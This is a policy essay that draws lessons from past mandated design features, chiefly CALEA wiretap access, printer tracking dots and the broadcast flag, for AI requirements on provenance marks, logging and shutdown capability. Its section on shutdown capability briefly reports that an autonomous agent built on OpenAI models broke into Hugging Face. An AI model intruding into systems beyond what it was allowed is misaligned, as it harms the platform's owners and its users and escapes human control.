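# What past mandated design features predict for requiring safety capabilities in AI models

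## What is a mandated design feature, and which ones are asked of AI systems?

A design mandate requires companies to build a particular capability into a product, whether or not buyers want it. Governments tend to impose one when the feature benefits someone other than the buyer. A telephone customer has no use for a wiretap port, and few printer buyers would pay extra for a machine that identifies itself on every page. Between the early 1990s and 2005, US authorities sought such features in telephone networks, colour laser printers and digital televisions. Lawmakers in the European Union, China, California and Washington now want comparable features in artificial intelligence: marks that identify what an AI system has produced, logs of what it has done, and a means of switching it off. The older cases involved expense, security problems, evasion and litigation, and they offer evidence about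 how the newer requirements are likely to fare.

Much of AI law takes forms other than design mandates. A duty to report requires a company to give the authorities certain information. Since January 2026, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, California has required developers to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. A duty to test requires a company to have its product examined. CBS News covered state laws of this kind in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Liability law leaves the design to the company and makes it pay damages if the product hurts someone. A company can satisfy all of these without adding anything to the product. A design mandate changes every unit, including the great majority that will never malfunction or be used by a criminal, so it raises questions about cost, security and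 evasion that a reporting duty does not.

Some design mandates specify how a product must be built, while others state what it must be able to do and leave the method to industry. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert classifies California's AI Transparency Act, which requires hidden marks in AI-generated media, as a "design requirement", although the act prescribes no single marking technique. A bill can also combine design mandates with other requirements. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the US House of Representatives, includes a design mandate that would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It would also require them to report serious incidents, which is not a design mandate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the same Congress that covers risk transparency,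 third-party audits and incident reporting.

### Three precedents

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to keep their networks ready for lawful interception, meaning wiretapping by authorities with legal authorisation. Congress passed it after the FBI told Congress that digital telephone equipment was making wiretaps harder. A carrier must be able to isolate a target's communications and call data and hand both to the police without the target noticing. As the Congressional Research Service recounts in *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the public network. A federal appeals court upheld that extension in June 2006, and CALEA is still in force.

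No known law requires the tiny yellow dots that some colour laser printers print across each page. Selected manufacturers added them under a deal with the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeit money. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worked out the pattern for one line of Xerox printers. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reported that the dots gave the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number. The discovery made the code public but didn't end the arrangement, because there was no statute to repeal or agency rule to challenge.

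The broadcast flag was an agency rule. Television broadcasters and the owners of films and programmes feared that viewers would share perfect digital copies over the internet. They asked the FCC to make receivers obey a "flag", a code in the broadcast signal that would stop the device from redistributing the programme. The FCC adopted the rule in November 2003 for equipment made from 1 July 2005. Eight weeks before that date, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, struck down the rule in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005) because Congress had never given the FCC power over what a receiver does once the broadcast is over.

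### Three capabilities asked of AI systems

A provenance mark is information attached to an output, or hidden in it, that shows where the output came from. For example, an image generator asked for a photograph of a flooded high street can attach metadata, such as a signed record of the tool and the time of creation. It can also add a watermark, which is a signal in the pixels that is too faint to see but that a detector can read.

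Logging is the automatic recording of what a system did, when, and for whom. For example, if an employer's AI system for ranking job applicants records each run, the data it used and the employee who handled the result, an inspector can reconstruct the decision months later when a rejected applicant complains. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires such records from "high-risk" systems, a term that covers AI in listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

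A shutdown capability is the technical means to stop a model from running, to slow it, or to cut off its users. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A shutdown capability would include the means to halt such an agent partway through and withdraw its access to the model. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure, Broadband Breakfast reports. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, also provides for a stop button or something like it, but that control is for the person who supervises a high-risk system day to day.

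Requiring a capability is legally separate from authorizing its use. CALEA gave the police no new power to listen. It only ensures that carriers can comply when the police get a court order, which they still need. The AI Kill Switch Act would do both, because the Department of Homeland Security could require the switch and order the shutdown.

Buyers would be less clearly indifferent to this capability than to wiretapping. One backer of the bill argued, in a statement published with it by the office of its lead sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win customers that their competitors cannot. If that is right, the market will supply some of this capability without a mandate. The mandate would then matter mainly for developers who would otherwise leave the capability out, or where a switch that meets customers' needs would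 not meet the government's.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether a company can comply with any of these requirements depends on where its model runs. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, set during training. The provider of a hosted model keeps this file on its own computers, runs the model there when a user sends a request over the network, and sends back the answer. Because every request passes through its computers, the provider can watermark a picture, log the request, or refuse to run the model.

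The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run, alter and share them. The developer gets no record of this use and cannot shut the model down on other people's machines. It can include software that marks generated pictures, but users can try to remove that software. Some companies offer another developer's open-weight model as an online service. They can mark what their own customers generate, log how those customers use the model and stop that use, but they have no control over other copies of the model.

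Legislators have begun to write this difference into law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, adds a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Its preamble suggests that providers track and report misuse if they keep "effective control", for instance through a web interface. It also says that corrective steps after someone defeats the safeguards should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, such as through open-source release.

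California relies on contracts where providers lack technical control. Under SB 1000, the amending statute (text in CalMatters, 2026), a provider that knows a licensee has altered its model so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a formal notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system, and to report which it did. The provider has no duty to look for such changes. These rules depend on the provider being able to identify the licensee, and someone who downloads a public file may never give a name. The act's term "GenAI hosting platform" can mislead, because it means a website that offers source code or weights for download, which is close to the opposite of a hosted model.

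### Where the requirements stand

The following table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Requirement | Instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 (logging) | EU regulation | Enacted but not yet applicable. Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight, including a means to stop) | EU regulation | Same postponement as Article 12 |
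| EU AI Act, Article 50 (disclosure and marking) | EU regulation | Applicable since 2 August 2026. Extra time to add marks to generators already on the market ended on 2 December 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | State statute | Applicable since 2 August 2026, after a postponement from 1 January 2026. Amended on 30 September 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Central government regulation | Enforced since 1 September 2025 |
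| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Bill | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and still in committee in late November. Not law |

The European dates come from the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for the listed sensitive uses. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the marking rules kept their August date. By then, more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice on how to meet them.

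The two European duties treat existing products differently. Providers of image, audio, video and text generators already on sale had to add marks within four months. This is a retrofit, the addition of a required feature to equipment or software already in use. For high-risk systems, the European Union largely avoided retrofits. A company that lawfully puts a model of such a system on the market before the new date can keep selling units of that model without logs or a stop function that meet the act, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Some employers may therefore be using recruitment software exempt from Article 12 well after December 2027.

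California's act has changed more. The legislature passed it in 2024, and in October 2025 the governor signed a second law, AB 853, that delayed its start by seven months, according to the law firm Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the statute and an analysis by the California State Assembly, although the Office of Senator Josh Becker gives the date as 1 August in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). Eight weeks after that date, SB 1000 rewrote parts of the act with immediate effect. It abolished the threshold of one million monthly users, so small providers now have the same duties as large ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Further duties begin for large online platforms in January 2027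 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices in 2028.

China enforced its rules with the least delay. The Cyberspace Administration of China published its *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in March 2025. They require visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Enforcement began less than six months later, and Caixin Global (2025) listed DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Douyin among the companies that had introduced labels or detection tools.

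The American shutdown requirement is the only entry in the table that is still a proposal. The official record of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) shows only its introduction. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Without one, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What a precedent can predict

The three cases can't be used to estimate how often design mandates succeed. They aren't a random sample of all the mandates ever attempted, one of them never operated, and success would mean something different in each: a completed wiretap, a counterfeiter caught, a film kept off the internet. A claim that two in three mandates survive would reflect only which cases happened to be selected.

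A precedent can show how a past requirement caused its result, and under what conditions. There is reason to expect the same result from an AI requirement that meets those conditions, but if one is missing, the precedent provides little evidence either way.

This can already be checked against missed deadlines. CALEA set October 1998 as the date for compliance before the police and the industry had agreed on a technical standard. The two sides disagreed about what it should contain, and manufacturers said they could not design equipment without one. The FCC moved the deadline to June 2000 because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the equipment would not otherwise be ready, and later moved it to June 2002. Articles 12 and 14 of the AI Act also had a fixed date and a standard that outside parties had yet to write. The European Union postponed them, giving late standards as a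 main reason, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. In China, the government issued a mandatory national standard for labels at about the same time as the labelling measures, and the deadline held. These are only a handful of cases, and a government that can command its industry may keep to its dates for other reasons. But they support the prediction that a fixed deadline will slip if the standard it depends on is unfinished, which can be tested the next time a mandate sets a date before its standard is written.

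The three precedents can support different predictions. CALEA has the longest official record. It concerns networks that carriers own and continue to operate after the feature is installed, so it is informative about hosted models, whose providers also keep control of the equipment, but much less so about weights that anyone can download. The printer dots are evidence of how long marks last, who learns to read them, and what happens when no legislature has set terms for their use. They can't help predict how a court would treat a marking law, because there was no law for a court to review. The broadcast flag shows how an agency can lose in court and how manufacturers and television programmers behave as a mandate approaches. However, no manufacturer was ever required to build it in, so nobody knows whether it would have kept programmes off the internet.

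## What did the wiretap mandate cost, and how long did it take?

The US government spent about $450 million on CALEA in the law's first decade. Carriers also spent their own money, and government auditors doubted that anyone could work out the full cost. At the end of that decade, most older switches on the fixed telephone network still had no working wiretap function. (A switch is the computer that routes calls and controls features such as call forwarding.) Large carriers reported, however, that every switch they had installed after the law's cut-off date complied.

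Most of this evidence comes from the Office of the Inspector General at the Department of Justice (DOJ), which audits the department, including the FBI. CALEA required the office to check progress every two years. Its 2004 report, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, covers roughly the first nine years, and it published reports with almost the same title in 2006 and 2008.

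### Who paid for what

Congress split the cost between the government and carriers according to when the equipment was installed. The government had to pay all reasonable costs of changing equipment in place on or before 1 January 1995. If the government didn't pay, the carrier didn't have to make the changes until it replaced or significantly upgraded the equipment, according to the U.S. Code. Carriers paid for changes to later equipment. They could ask the FCC to find that compliance was not reasonably achievable, but by 2006 the FCC had never granted that relief.

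Congress authorised $500 million as a compromise between rough estimates. Before the act passed, the industry predicted a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion, and the FBI's director predicted $500 million to $1 billion. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General noted in 2004 that both sides' figures generally lacked formal engineering analysis to support them.

The FBI spent most of the money on software. It paid five manufacturers, including Nortel, Lucent and Motorola, so that carriers could use the manufacturers' wiretap software free of charge, rather than reimbursing carriers one at a time. The manufacturers first asked for $734 million and settled for about $447 million. The auditors would not say whether that was a fair price, because the manufacturers had refused to hand over adequate cost data.

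Even after the software was licensed, the carrier had to activate it, write procedures for using it and, in a few cases, add hardware before a wiretap was possible. The FBI's lawyers warned in 2000 that Congress would have to provide more money for this stage. By December 2003 the FBI estimated that it needed $204 million more than the roughly $50 million it had left.

Carriers and police forces had costs that the fund did not cover. One carrier told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General for the 2006 audit that it had spent about $40 million on compliance. Police paid carriers about $2,200 for a wiretap with the CALEA features, compared with about $250 for a traditional one, and some agencies kept ordering traditional wiretaps because they couldn't afford the new ones. But carriers could start the new taps remotely, whereas previously their staff and the police both had to travel to the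 switch.

### New switches and old ones

The best-known figure on CALEA's progress deserves less weight than it usually gets. It is an FBI estimate in the 2006 audit that wiretap software was active on only 10 to 20 percent of wireline (fixed-line) switches, against about 50 percent of older mobile switches and 90 percent of newer ones. The FBI had given the same percentages two years earlier, and the 2004 audit describes them in one place as a share of all equipment and in another as a share of the software already installed. Only about 42 percent of wireline switches had the software at that time, so if the second description is right, it was active on only 4 to 8 percent of all wireline switches.

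The auditors' interviews with carriers are more informative because they separate old equipment from new. Five wireline carriers gave the DOJ Office of the Inspector General these counts for the 2006 audit:

| Carrier | Older switches (to 1 January 1995) | Of these, compliant | Newer switches | Of these, compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,900 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| B | 634 | 634 | 113 | 113 |
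| C | Not counted separately | – | 270 | 270 |
| D | 1,311 | 989 | 380 | 380 |
| E | 290 | 1 | 222 | 222 |
| Total | 4,135 | 1,624 (39%) | 1,285 | 1,285 (100%) |

Three mobile carriers, which had only newer switches, reported 872 out of 872.

These are the carriers' own counts, and they cover fewer than half of the country's wireline switches. A separate FBI survey in December 2005 had worse results. The 258 carriers that replied said that 1,530 of their 3,858 switches, or nearly 40 percent, could not deliver a compliant wiretap. Only 320 of those switches failed because the software was missing or inactive. The other 1,210 had active software, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported in 2008 that the carriers hadn't trained their staff to use it or had otherwise not made it available to the police.

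Even with that caveat, the gap between older and newer switches is very large, and it appears within single companies. Carrier A had finished all 300 of its newer switches and none of its 1,900 older ones. The FBI's licences covered the software for both, so its price can't be the reason. The carriers said they were waiting for the FBI to pay for activation on the older switches, which legally counted as compliant until it did. On newer switches, carriers were responsible for compliance themselves, and they could add the wiretap software during upgrades they were going to make anyway.

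Activation itself turned out to be cheap. In late 2005 the FBI agreed to pay Verizon $2.9 million for 1,158 older switches and BellSouth $1.6 million for 667, or roughly $2,500 and $2,400 a switch. At that rate, activating all 11,742 older wireline switches in the 2004 audit would have cost about $29 million, less than the $45 million still in the fund. Other networks may have been harder to convert, and the calculation assumes that the software was already in place. But the asking prices suggest that bargaining was a large part of the problem, since a carrier with no duty to act could hold out for its price. Another carrier first asked for $170 million, and the FBI broke off the talks. BellSouth had earlier told the FCC that the extra functions the FBI wanted would cost it $193 million to $286 million, depending partly on whether the FBI bought the software.

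The delay also made the retrofit less useful. By 2004, 88 percent of authorised wiretaps were for portable devices. When auditors asked for examples of failed intercepts, the FBI supplied 23, and none involved a fixed line. The auditors advised the FBI to reconsider spending more on old switches. In 2007 Congress took back over $40 million from the fund, which ended the FBI's plans for further agreements.

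### The dispute over the standard

CALEA listed the capabilities carriers must have and let the industry write the technical standard. A carrier that followed the industry's standard counted as compliant, unless someone persuaded the FCC that the standard was deficient. The FBI published its requirements in June 1996. The industry published its standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997, more than three years after the act passed. The standard left out nine functions the FBI wanted.

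These nine became known as the "punchlist". One would let police keep listening to a conference call after the target had put the other parties on hold. Another would tell them who had joined or left the call. The most expensive item covered digits that a caller dials after the call connects. They may be a second telephone number, as when someone uses a calling card, but they may also be a bank account number or voicemail password.

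The DOJ asked the FCC in March 1998 to add all nine functions. The following year the FCC (1999) ordered carriers to provide six. Telephone companies and privacy groups challenged four of the six, and in August 2000 the D.C. Circuit set them aside and sent them back to the agency. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Tatel (2000) found that the FCC had not explained why the act required the functions or how it would protect the private digits.

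The court also rejected the FCC's treatment of cost. The agency had relied on five manufacturers' forecasts of their own revenue, which were $916 million for the industry standard and $414 million for the punchlist. Other estimates for the standard alone ran as high as $4 billion. The FCC then declared the extra cost of the punchlist "not so exorbitant" as to rule out its functions. When the judges asked whether an increase twice as large would have been too much, the agency's lawyer replied, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise."

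The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002) reimposed the same four functions, with fuller reasons. By then the FBI had bought the software for over 90 percent of switches, and most carriers could install it during routine upgrades. The order, issued on 11 April, set a deadline of 30 June 2002 for all six functions. One carrier later told the auditors that wiretap software generally took 18 to 24 months to develop. The deadline was conceivable only because the manufacturers had already put the six functions into a single upgrade during the litigation.

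The FBI and the industry blamed each other for the delay. One carrier's representatives said the FBI opposed any standard that didn't contain everything it wanted, and suggested that the FBI should have secured the basic functions first and added others later. The FBI complained that it had only one vote in the standards groups, so manufacturers and carriers could easily outvote it.

The auditors concluded that this dispute was the main reason for the delay on fixed lines. It explains why everyone started late. But it held up old and new switches alike, so it can't explain why the same carriers then finished one group and not the other, which the payment rule explains better.

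### Extensions, and a count that nobody could make

From 2000 the FBI offered carriers a trade. A carrier that submitted a schedule for activating its switches, with the places that mattered most to police first, would get the FBI's support when it asked the FCC for more time. Carriers used the offer in three rounds:

| Carriers applied | Extension sought until | Carriers | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
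| January to June 2000 | June 2002 | about 1,400 | 10,784 |
| May to June 2002 | June 2004 | 607 | 7,317 |
| May to June 2004 | June 2006 | about 400 | 1,287 |

The number of carriers fell from 1,400 originally to 400 in the last round. The FBI took this as progress and concluded that the missing carriers, about 1,000 of them, must now be compliant. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not accept this conclusion. States license telephone carriers, and even the FCC did not know how many there were. The 400 carriers in the last round were not necessarily among the original 1,400, and no rule required carriers to report which of their switches complied.

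According to the carrier interviews, five companies alone had 2,511 older switches without active software, almost twice the number covered by the last round of extensions. Carriers didn't need to request an extension for equipment that the law already deemed compliant, so the absence of a request did not show that a switch had active software.

A judge could fine a carrier that didn't comply up to $10,000 a day, but by 2006 the DOJ had never sought an enforcement order. An industry representative argued that the department must therefore never have lost important evidence through non-compliance. The FBI answered that it couldn't sue carriers that held extensions or whose old equipment was exempt. Local police explained that they didn't bother to get a wiretap order if they knew the carrier couldn't carry out the tap.

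### The universities' $7 billion forecast

When the FCC extended CALEA to internet access in 2005, universities feared they would have to rebuild their campus networks. The New York Times' *Colleges Protest Call to Upgrade Online Systems* (2005) reported their estimate that new switches and routers would cost at least $7 billion, not counting installation and staff. An official of the American Council on Education, which was preparing to sue, said that even the lowest estimates would add an average of $450 a year to tuition at most universities. The University of Illinois, already partway through a $20 million network upgrade, expected to buy 2,100 devices for $13 million.

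Technology experts retained by the universities produced the $7 billion figure by assuming that police would need remote access to traffic from every connection point on campus, including those in dormitories, libraries and laboratories. Government officials told the newspaper that the order covered only the point where a campus network met the outside world. The FCC later said the same in a court brief, according to Virginia Tech.

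The appeals court that upheld the extension in 2006 also confirmed that it excluded private networks. *CALEA Policy Frequently Asked Questions*, written for EDUCAUSE, the universities' technology association, told members that most campuses would be exempt and that the rest would have to comply only at the gateway to the internet. Lawyers at K&L Gates wrote in *D.C. Circuit Upholds Extension of CALEA to VoIP and Broadband Providers* (2006) that the court might reject even the gateway requirement if the FCC tried to enforce it against private networks.

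By the deadline of 14 May 2007, most campuses had decided they were exempt, according to EdTech Magazine's *CALEA Deadline Passes* (2007). The magazine put the price of an upgrade at $100,000 or more for most institutions. At $100,000 each, $7 billion would pay for 70,000 upgrades, but the country has only a few thousand colleges. After a few weeks' work, Texas A&M University showed that it could intercept internet calls to the required standard without expensive changes to its switches, though it had not yet worked out how to collect other data.

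The universities' forecast may have been reasonable for the rule they feared, but nobody can check because they never had to carry out that rule. The cost depended on the rule's scope, which was still unsettled when they published the number. They also had good reason to estimate the cost of the broadest reading, since they were asking for an exemption.

### What comparable duties might cost AI developers

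Forecasts for AI regulation show a similar spread, and the people who make them often have a stake in the result. The main official source in Europe is Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission ordered for its draft AI Act. Its headline estimate put compliance at 17 percent of the total cost of an AI investment, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.

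The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft, used the Commission's assessment to calculate that the draft would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, or €31 billion over five years. The estimate received so much press coverage that CEPS (2021), the research institute that had led the Commission's study, published a reply on how to read the study's figures.

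Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a new cost. The think tank included a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it builds its products, which can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff left it out, saying that most companies making AI systems already had one. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) gives both positions, though ITIF is the think tank's parent organisation. The total also depends on how many systems the law classes as high-risk, just as the universities' total depended on which parts of a campus the wiretap rule covered.

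The estimates are far lower for the largest developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated what general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, would cost to bring into compliance with the strictest version of the rules then under consideration. The figure was between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model, or €70,000 to €1.34 million for every €100 million. The Future Society, a non-profit that favours regulation, published the figures in the month when the EU's institutions were settling the act, so its estimate needs as much caution as the think tank's.

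Both groups could be roughly right about different companies. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, and a company that spends hundreds of millions on one model will hardly notice a sum that could bankrupt a start-up. The Center for Data Innovation claimed that a firm with up to 50 employees could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the claim was false and came from confusing two documents. But evidence on the burden on small firms is still lacking. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that a total for the whole economy, such as the one in the Commission's study, can't show whether small firms bear a disproportionate share.

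The Commission has since acknowledged part of the problem. When it proposed simpler paperwork for smaller companies in November 2025, it estimated savings of at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). The Commission was promoting its own proposal, and the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called the savings estimates for the wider package simplistic and one-sided.

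All of these totals cover whole packages of duties, including documentation and risk controls, so at best they set an upper limit on the cost of a single feature such as a watermark, a log or a stop control. The American shutdown bill is still in committee, and Congress's budget office normally estimates a bill's cost only after a committee has approved it. For these three features, CALEA's division between old and new equipment is a better guide than the totals.

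Marking is the only duty the EU has applied to products already on sale. William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that industry groups argued even a six-month grace period would be too short. The EU gave them four months. Companies that ask for more time have a reason to overstate how long they need, though the telephone carrier that gave the auditors an estimate for wiretap software also put the development time at well over a year. Two differences should make this retrofit easier than the telephone one. The provider of a hosted model can add a mark centrally for all its users, while a carrier had to activate thousands of separate switches. The EU also does not offer to pay, so a provider gains nothing by waiting for a better price.

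The EU's logging requirement exempts high-risk AI systems already on the market, as CALEA exempted old switches. Both exemptions last until a system is significantly changed, but the EU's is wider. The FBI applied the CALEA cut-off to each specific switching system, so the number of exempt switches could only fall. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the EU's exemption also covers new units of an old model. The number of exempt systems can therefore grow after the requirement takes effect, and a company that wants to avoid the cost of logging has a reason to keep selling an old design.

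In 1998 the telephone industry sued over the meaning of "installed or deployed", the cut-off that determined which switches the government had to pay for. The government won after more than two years. A similar dispute could arise in Europe over which design changes are "significant", especially for AI systems that their makers update every few weeks.

A shutdown capability would be cheapest to build into new systems too, but the software may be the smaller part of the expense. In the FBI's 2005 survey, untrained staff and similar administrative failures disabled almost four times as many switches as missing or inactive software did. A developer would likewise need to pay every year for people on call who knew how to stop a model and had practised doing it. The AI Kill Switch Act also provides for a 90-day rulemaking, which is short compared with the more than three years the telephone industry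 needed to produce its first wiretap standard under CALEA.

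## Did built-in wiretap access make phone networks less secure?

Built-in wiretap access made phone networks less secure, mainly by giving intruders more to exploit once they were inside. In Greece, intruders used a mobile network's wiretap function to eavesdrop on the prime minister. In the United States two decades later, Chinese hackers entered phone companies through ordinary security flaws and copied information from the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. There is no good evidence that the intruders got in through the wiretap function in either case.

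### How lawful interception works

Once the police have a court order, a carrier employee enters the target's number in a management program, which passes the instruction to the switch. The switch then copies each call to or from that number and sends the copy to the police, along with data on who called whom and when. The original call goes through as usual. According to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), CALEA also requires carriers to protect information about the surveillance and communications that the police have no authority to intercept.

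The features that make built-in wiretap access useful to the police also make it useful to a spy. The people on a call can't tell that anyone is copying it. The switch can copy any customer's calls, though no court will ever authorise a tap on most customers. Carriers can start a tap remotely, so an intruder doesn't need to enter the building. The program that manages the taps also holds a list of people under surveillance, which a foreign intelligence service could use to learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered.

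Critics call such a function a backdoor, a way into a system that its makers built for an authorised party but that others might also use. Security experts warned Congress of this danger before it passed CALEA. Louis Freeh, then the FBI's director, told Congress that their fears were "unfounded and misplaced", according to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden quoted in Techdirt's *Wyden*.

### The Greek wiretaps

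From August 2004 to March 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on the network of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. The targets included Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens and an employee of the US embassy. The standard technical account is *The Athens Affair* (2007) by the computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis.

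Vodafone's switches came from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, whose interception product had two parts. Software in the switch copied the calls, and a separate management program let the operator's staff order taps and keep a record of them. An upgrade in 2003 put the copying software on Vodafone's switches, but Vodafone had not bought the management program. Its staff therefore had no official list of taps to compare with what the switches were doing.

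The intruders planted software that sent commands directly to the copying function and routed the copied calls to 14 prepaid mobile phones. The software also hid itself from the commands administrators used to inspect a switch. In January 2005, an update to the intruders' software stopped some text messages from getting through. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the rogue program in March. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed within days, which warned the intruders and made it much harder to trace the 14 phones. The Greek authority for communications privacy later fined Vodafone €76 million.

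In this case the intruders used the switches' built-in interception function to copy calls. How they first reached the switches remains uncertain, and an insider may have helped them. They were skilled enough to alter a running switch without crashing it, so they might have been able to write their own code for copying calls. The built-in function may therefore have saved them work rather than made the operation possible. CALEA did not apply in Greece, so the case is evidence about the risk of having interception software on a switch, whether a law or a commercial decision put it there.

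### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to China. Its intrusions into American phone and internet companies became public in September 2024. The FCC counts at least eight breached companies, while *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) puts the number at nine or more, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates for president and vice president. Officials later estimated that the wider campaign had affected at least 600 organisations in more than 80 countries, according to Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules*.

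The FCC says the hackers got in through publicly known software flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses", rather than undiscovered flaws. A joint advisory from American and allied agencies described attacks on the routers of large telecommunications companies, from which the hackers moved into other networks over trusted connections. Two former US officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old and insecure system that phone networks use to exchange calls and messages, though one said the group had used it for some early reconnaissance.

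The wiretap systems were one of several targets. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the hackers had broken into AT&T, Lumen and Verizon to reach the systems that handle law enforcement requests, according to a passage quoted in *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025). In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the FBI had confirmed in April 2025 that the hackers accessed these systems and copied selected information.

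It is still unclear whether the hackers also used the wiretap systems to listen to calls, as the intruders in Greece did. Cantwell's letter quotes US officials as saying that the group could "record phone calls at will". The group may have used the wiretap systems to do this, but hackers who control a carrier's routers may have other ways to copy traffic. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major incidents, might have settled the matter. The Trump administration disbanded it in January 2025, partway through its investigation, according to Nextgov's *Salt Typhoon hacks ‘a wake up call’ to secure telecom services* (2025).

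### Would it have happened without CALEA?

Some experts blame the law. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at Georgetown University, told a House committee on 2 April 2025 that CALEA had made the hack possible, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Susan Landau, another long-standing critic of wiretap mandates, told JED that the attack exploited vulnerabilities that came directly from CALEA.

The public evidence doesn't show that the hackers got in through the wiretap access CALEA requires. The same campaign also reached transport companies, military networks and hotels, and hotels don't have CALEA wiretap equipment. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in December 2025, one witness wanted carriers held responsible for basic precautions such as installing security updates, replacing default passwords and encrypting data. Carriers would have needed these precautions even without CALEA. They would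 also have kept some record of court orders, from which a spy could have learned something about who was under surveillance.

In his written testimony, Blaze argued more carefully that phone networks have changed completely in three decades, while the capabilities that CALEA requires of them have hardly changed. When Congress passed the law, wiretapping commonly meant attaching equipment to a telephone line. Carriers now run their networks on remotely managed computers connected to many other systems. Breaking into them has become "little different from performing any other kind of computer intrusion", according to the testimony as quoted by Schneier. Blaze concluded that something like Salt Typhoon had been inevitable.

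This argument is compatible with the evidence that the hackers used ordinary flaws, because if wiretap controls run on ordinary networked computers, an attacker needs only an ordinary flaw to get near them. CALEA ensured that every carrier had something especially valuable for an attacker to find. Nobody can say how much of the damage resulted from that, since there is no comparable American phone network without the mandate.

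In a passage reproduced in Muffett's *Matt Blaze* (2025), Blaze proposed two changes as a minimum. Congress should require rigorous security testing of wiretap functions, repeated as carriers introduce new equipment, and the functions should be off by default in places with no active taps. The Greek case suggests that the second change would offer limited protection. Vodafone had no way of ordering taps through the function, but the code was present and the intruders activated it themselves. An attacker would still have to turn the function on, which a carrier watching for this might notice. Not installing the software on switches that don't need it would be safer, but it would conflict with CALEA's requirement that carriers be ready to tap any customer.

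### The security duty in section 105

Under the security requirement in section 105 of CALEA, a carrier must ensure that any interception "effected within its switching premises" can be activated only with lawful authorisation. The dispute after Salt Typhoon was about how much of a carrier's network the requirement covers and who can enforce it.

On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, the Democratic-led FCC ruled that section 105 requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone. The agency said a carrier was unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords, limiting access by role and requiring a second form of identification at login. It added that failing to fix known flaws would also appear to breach the duty. The measures had to cover the whole company, because an intruder could enter through an office computer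 or a supplier and work towards the wiretap systems from there.

The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed detailed rules requiring carriers, broadcasters and others to write and carry out cybersecurity plans. Those rules never became binding, although Axios later described yearly confirmation of such plans as an existing requirement.

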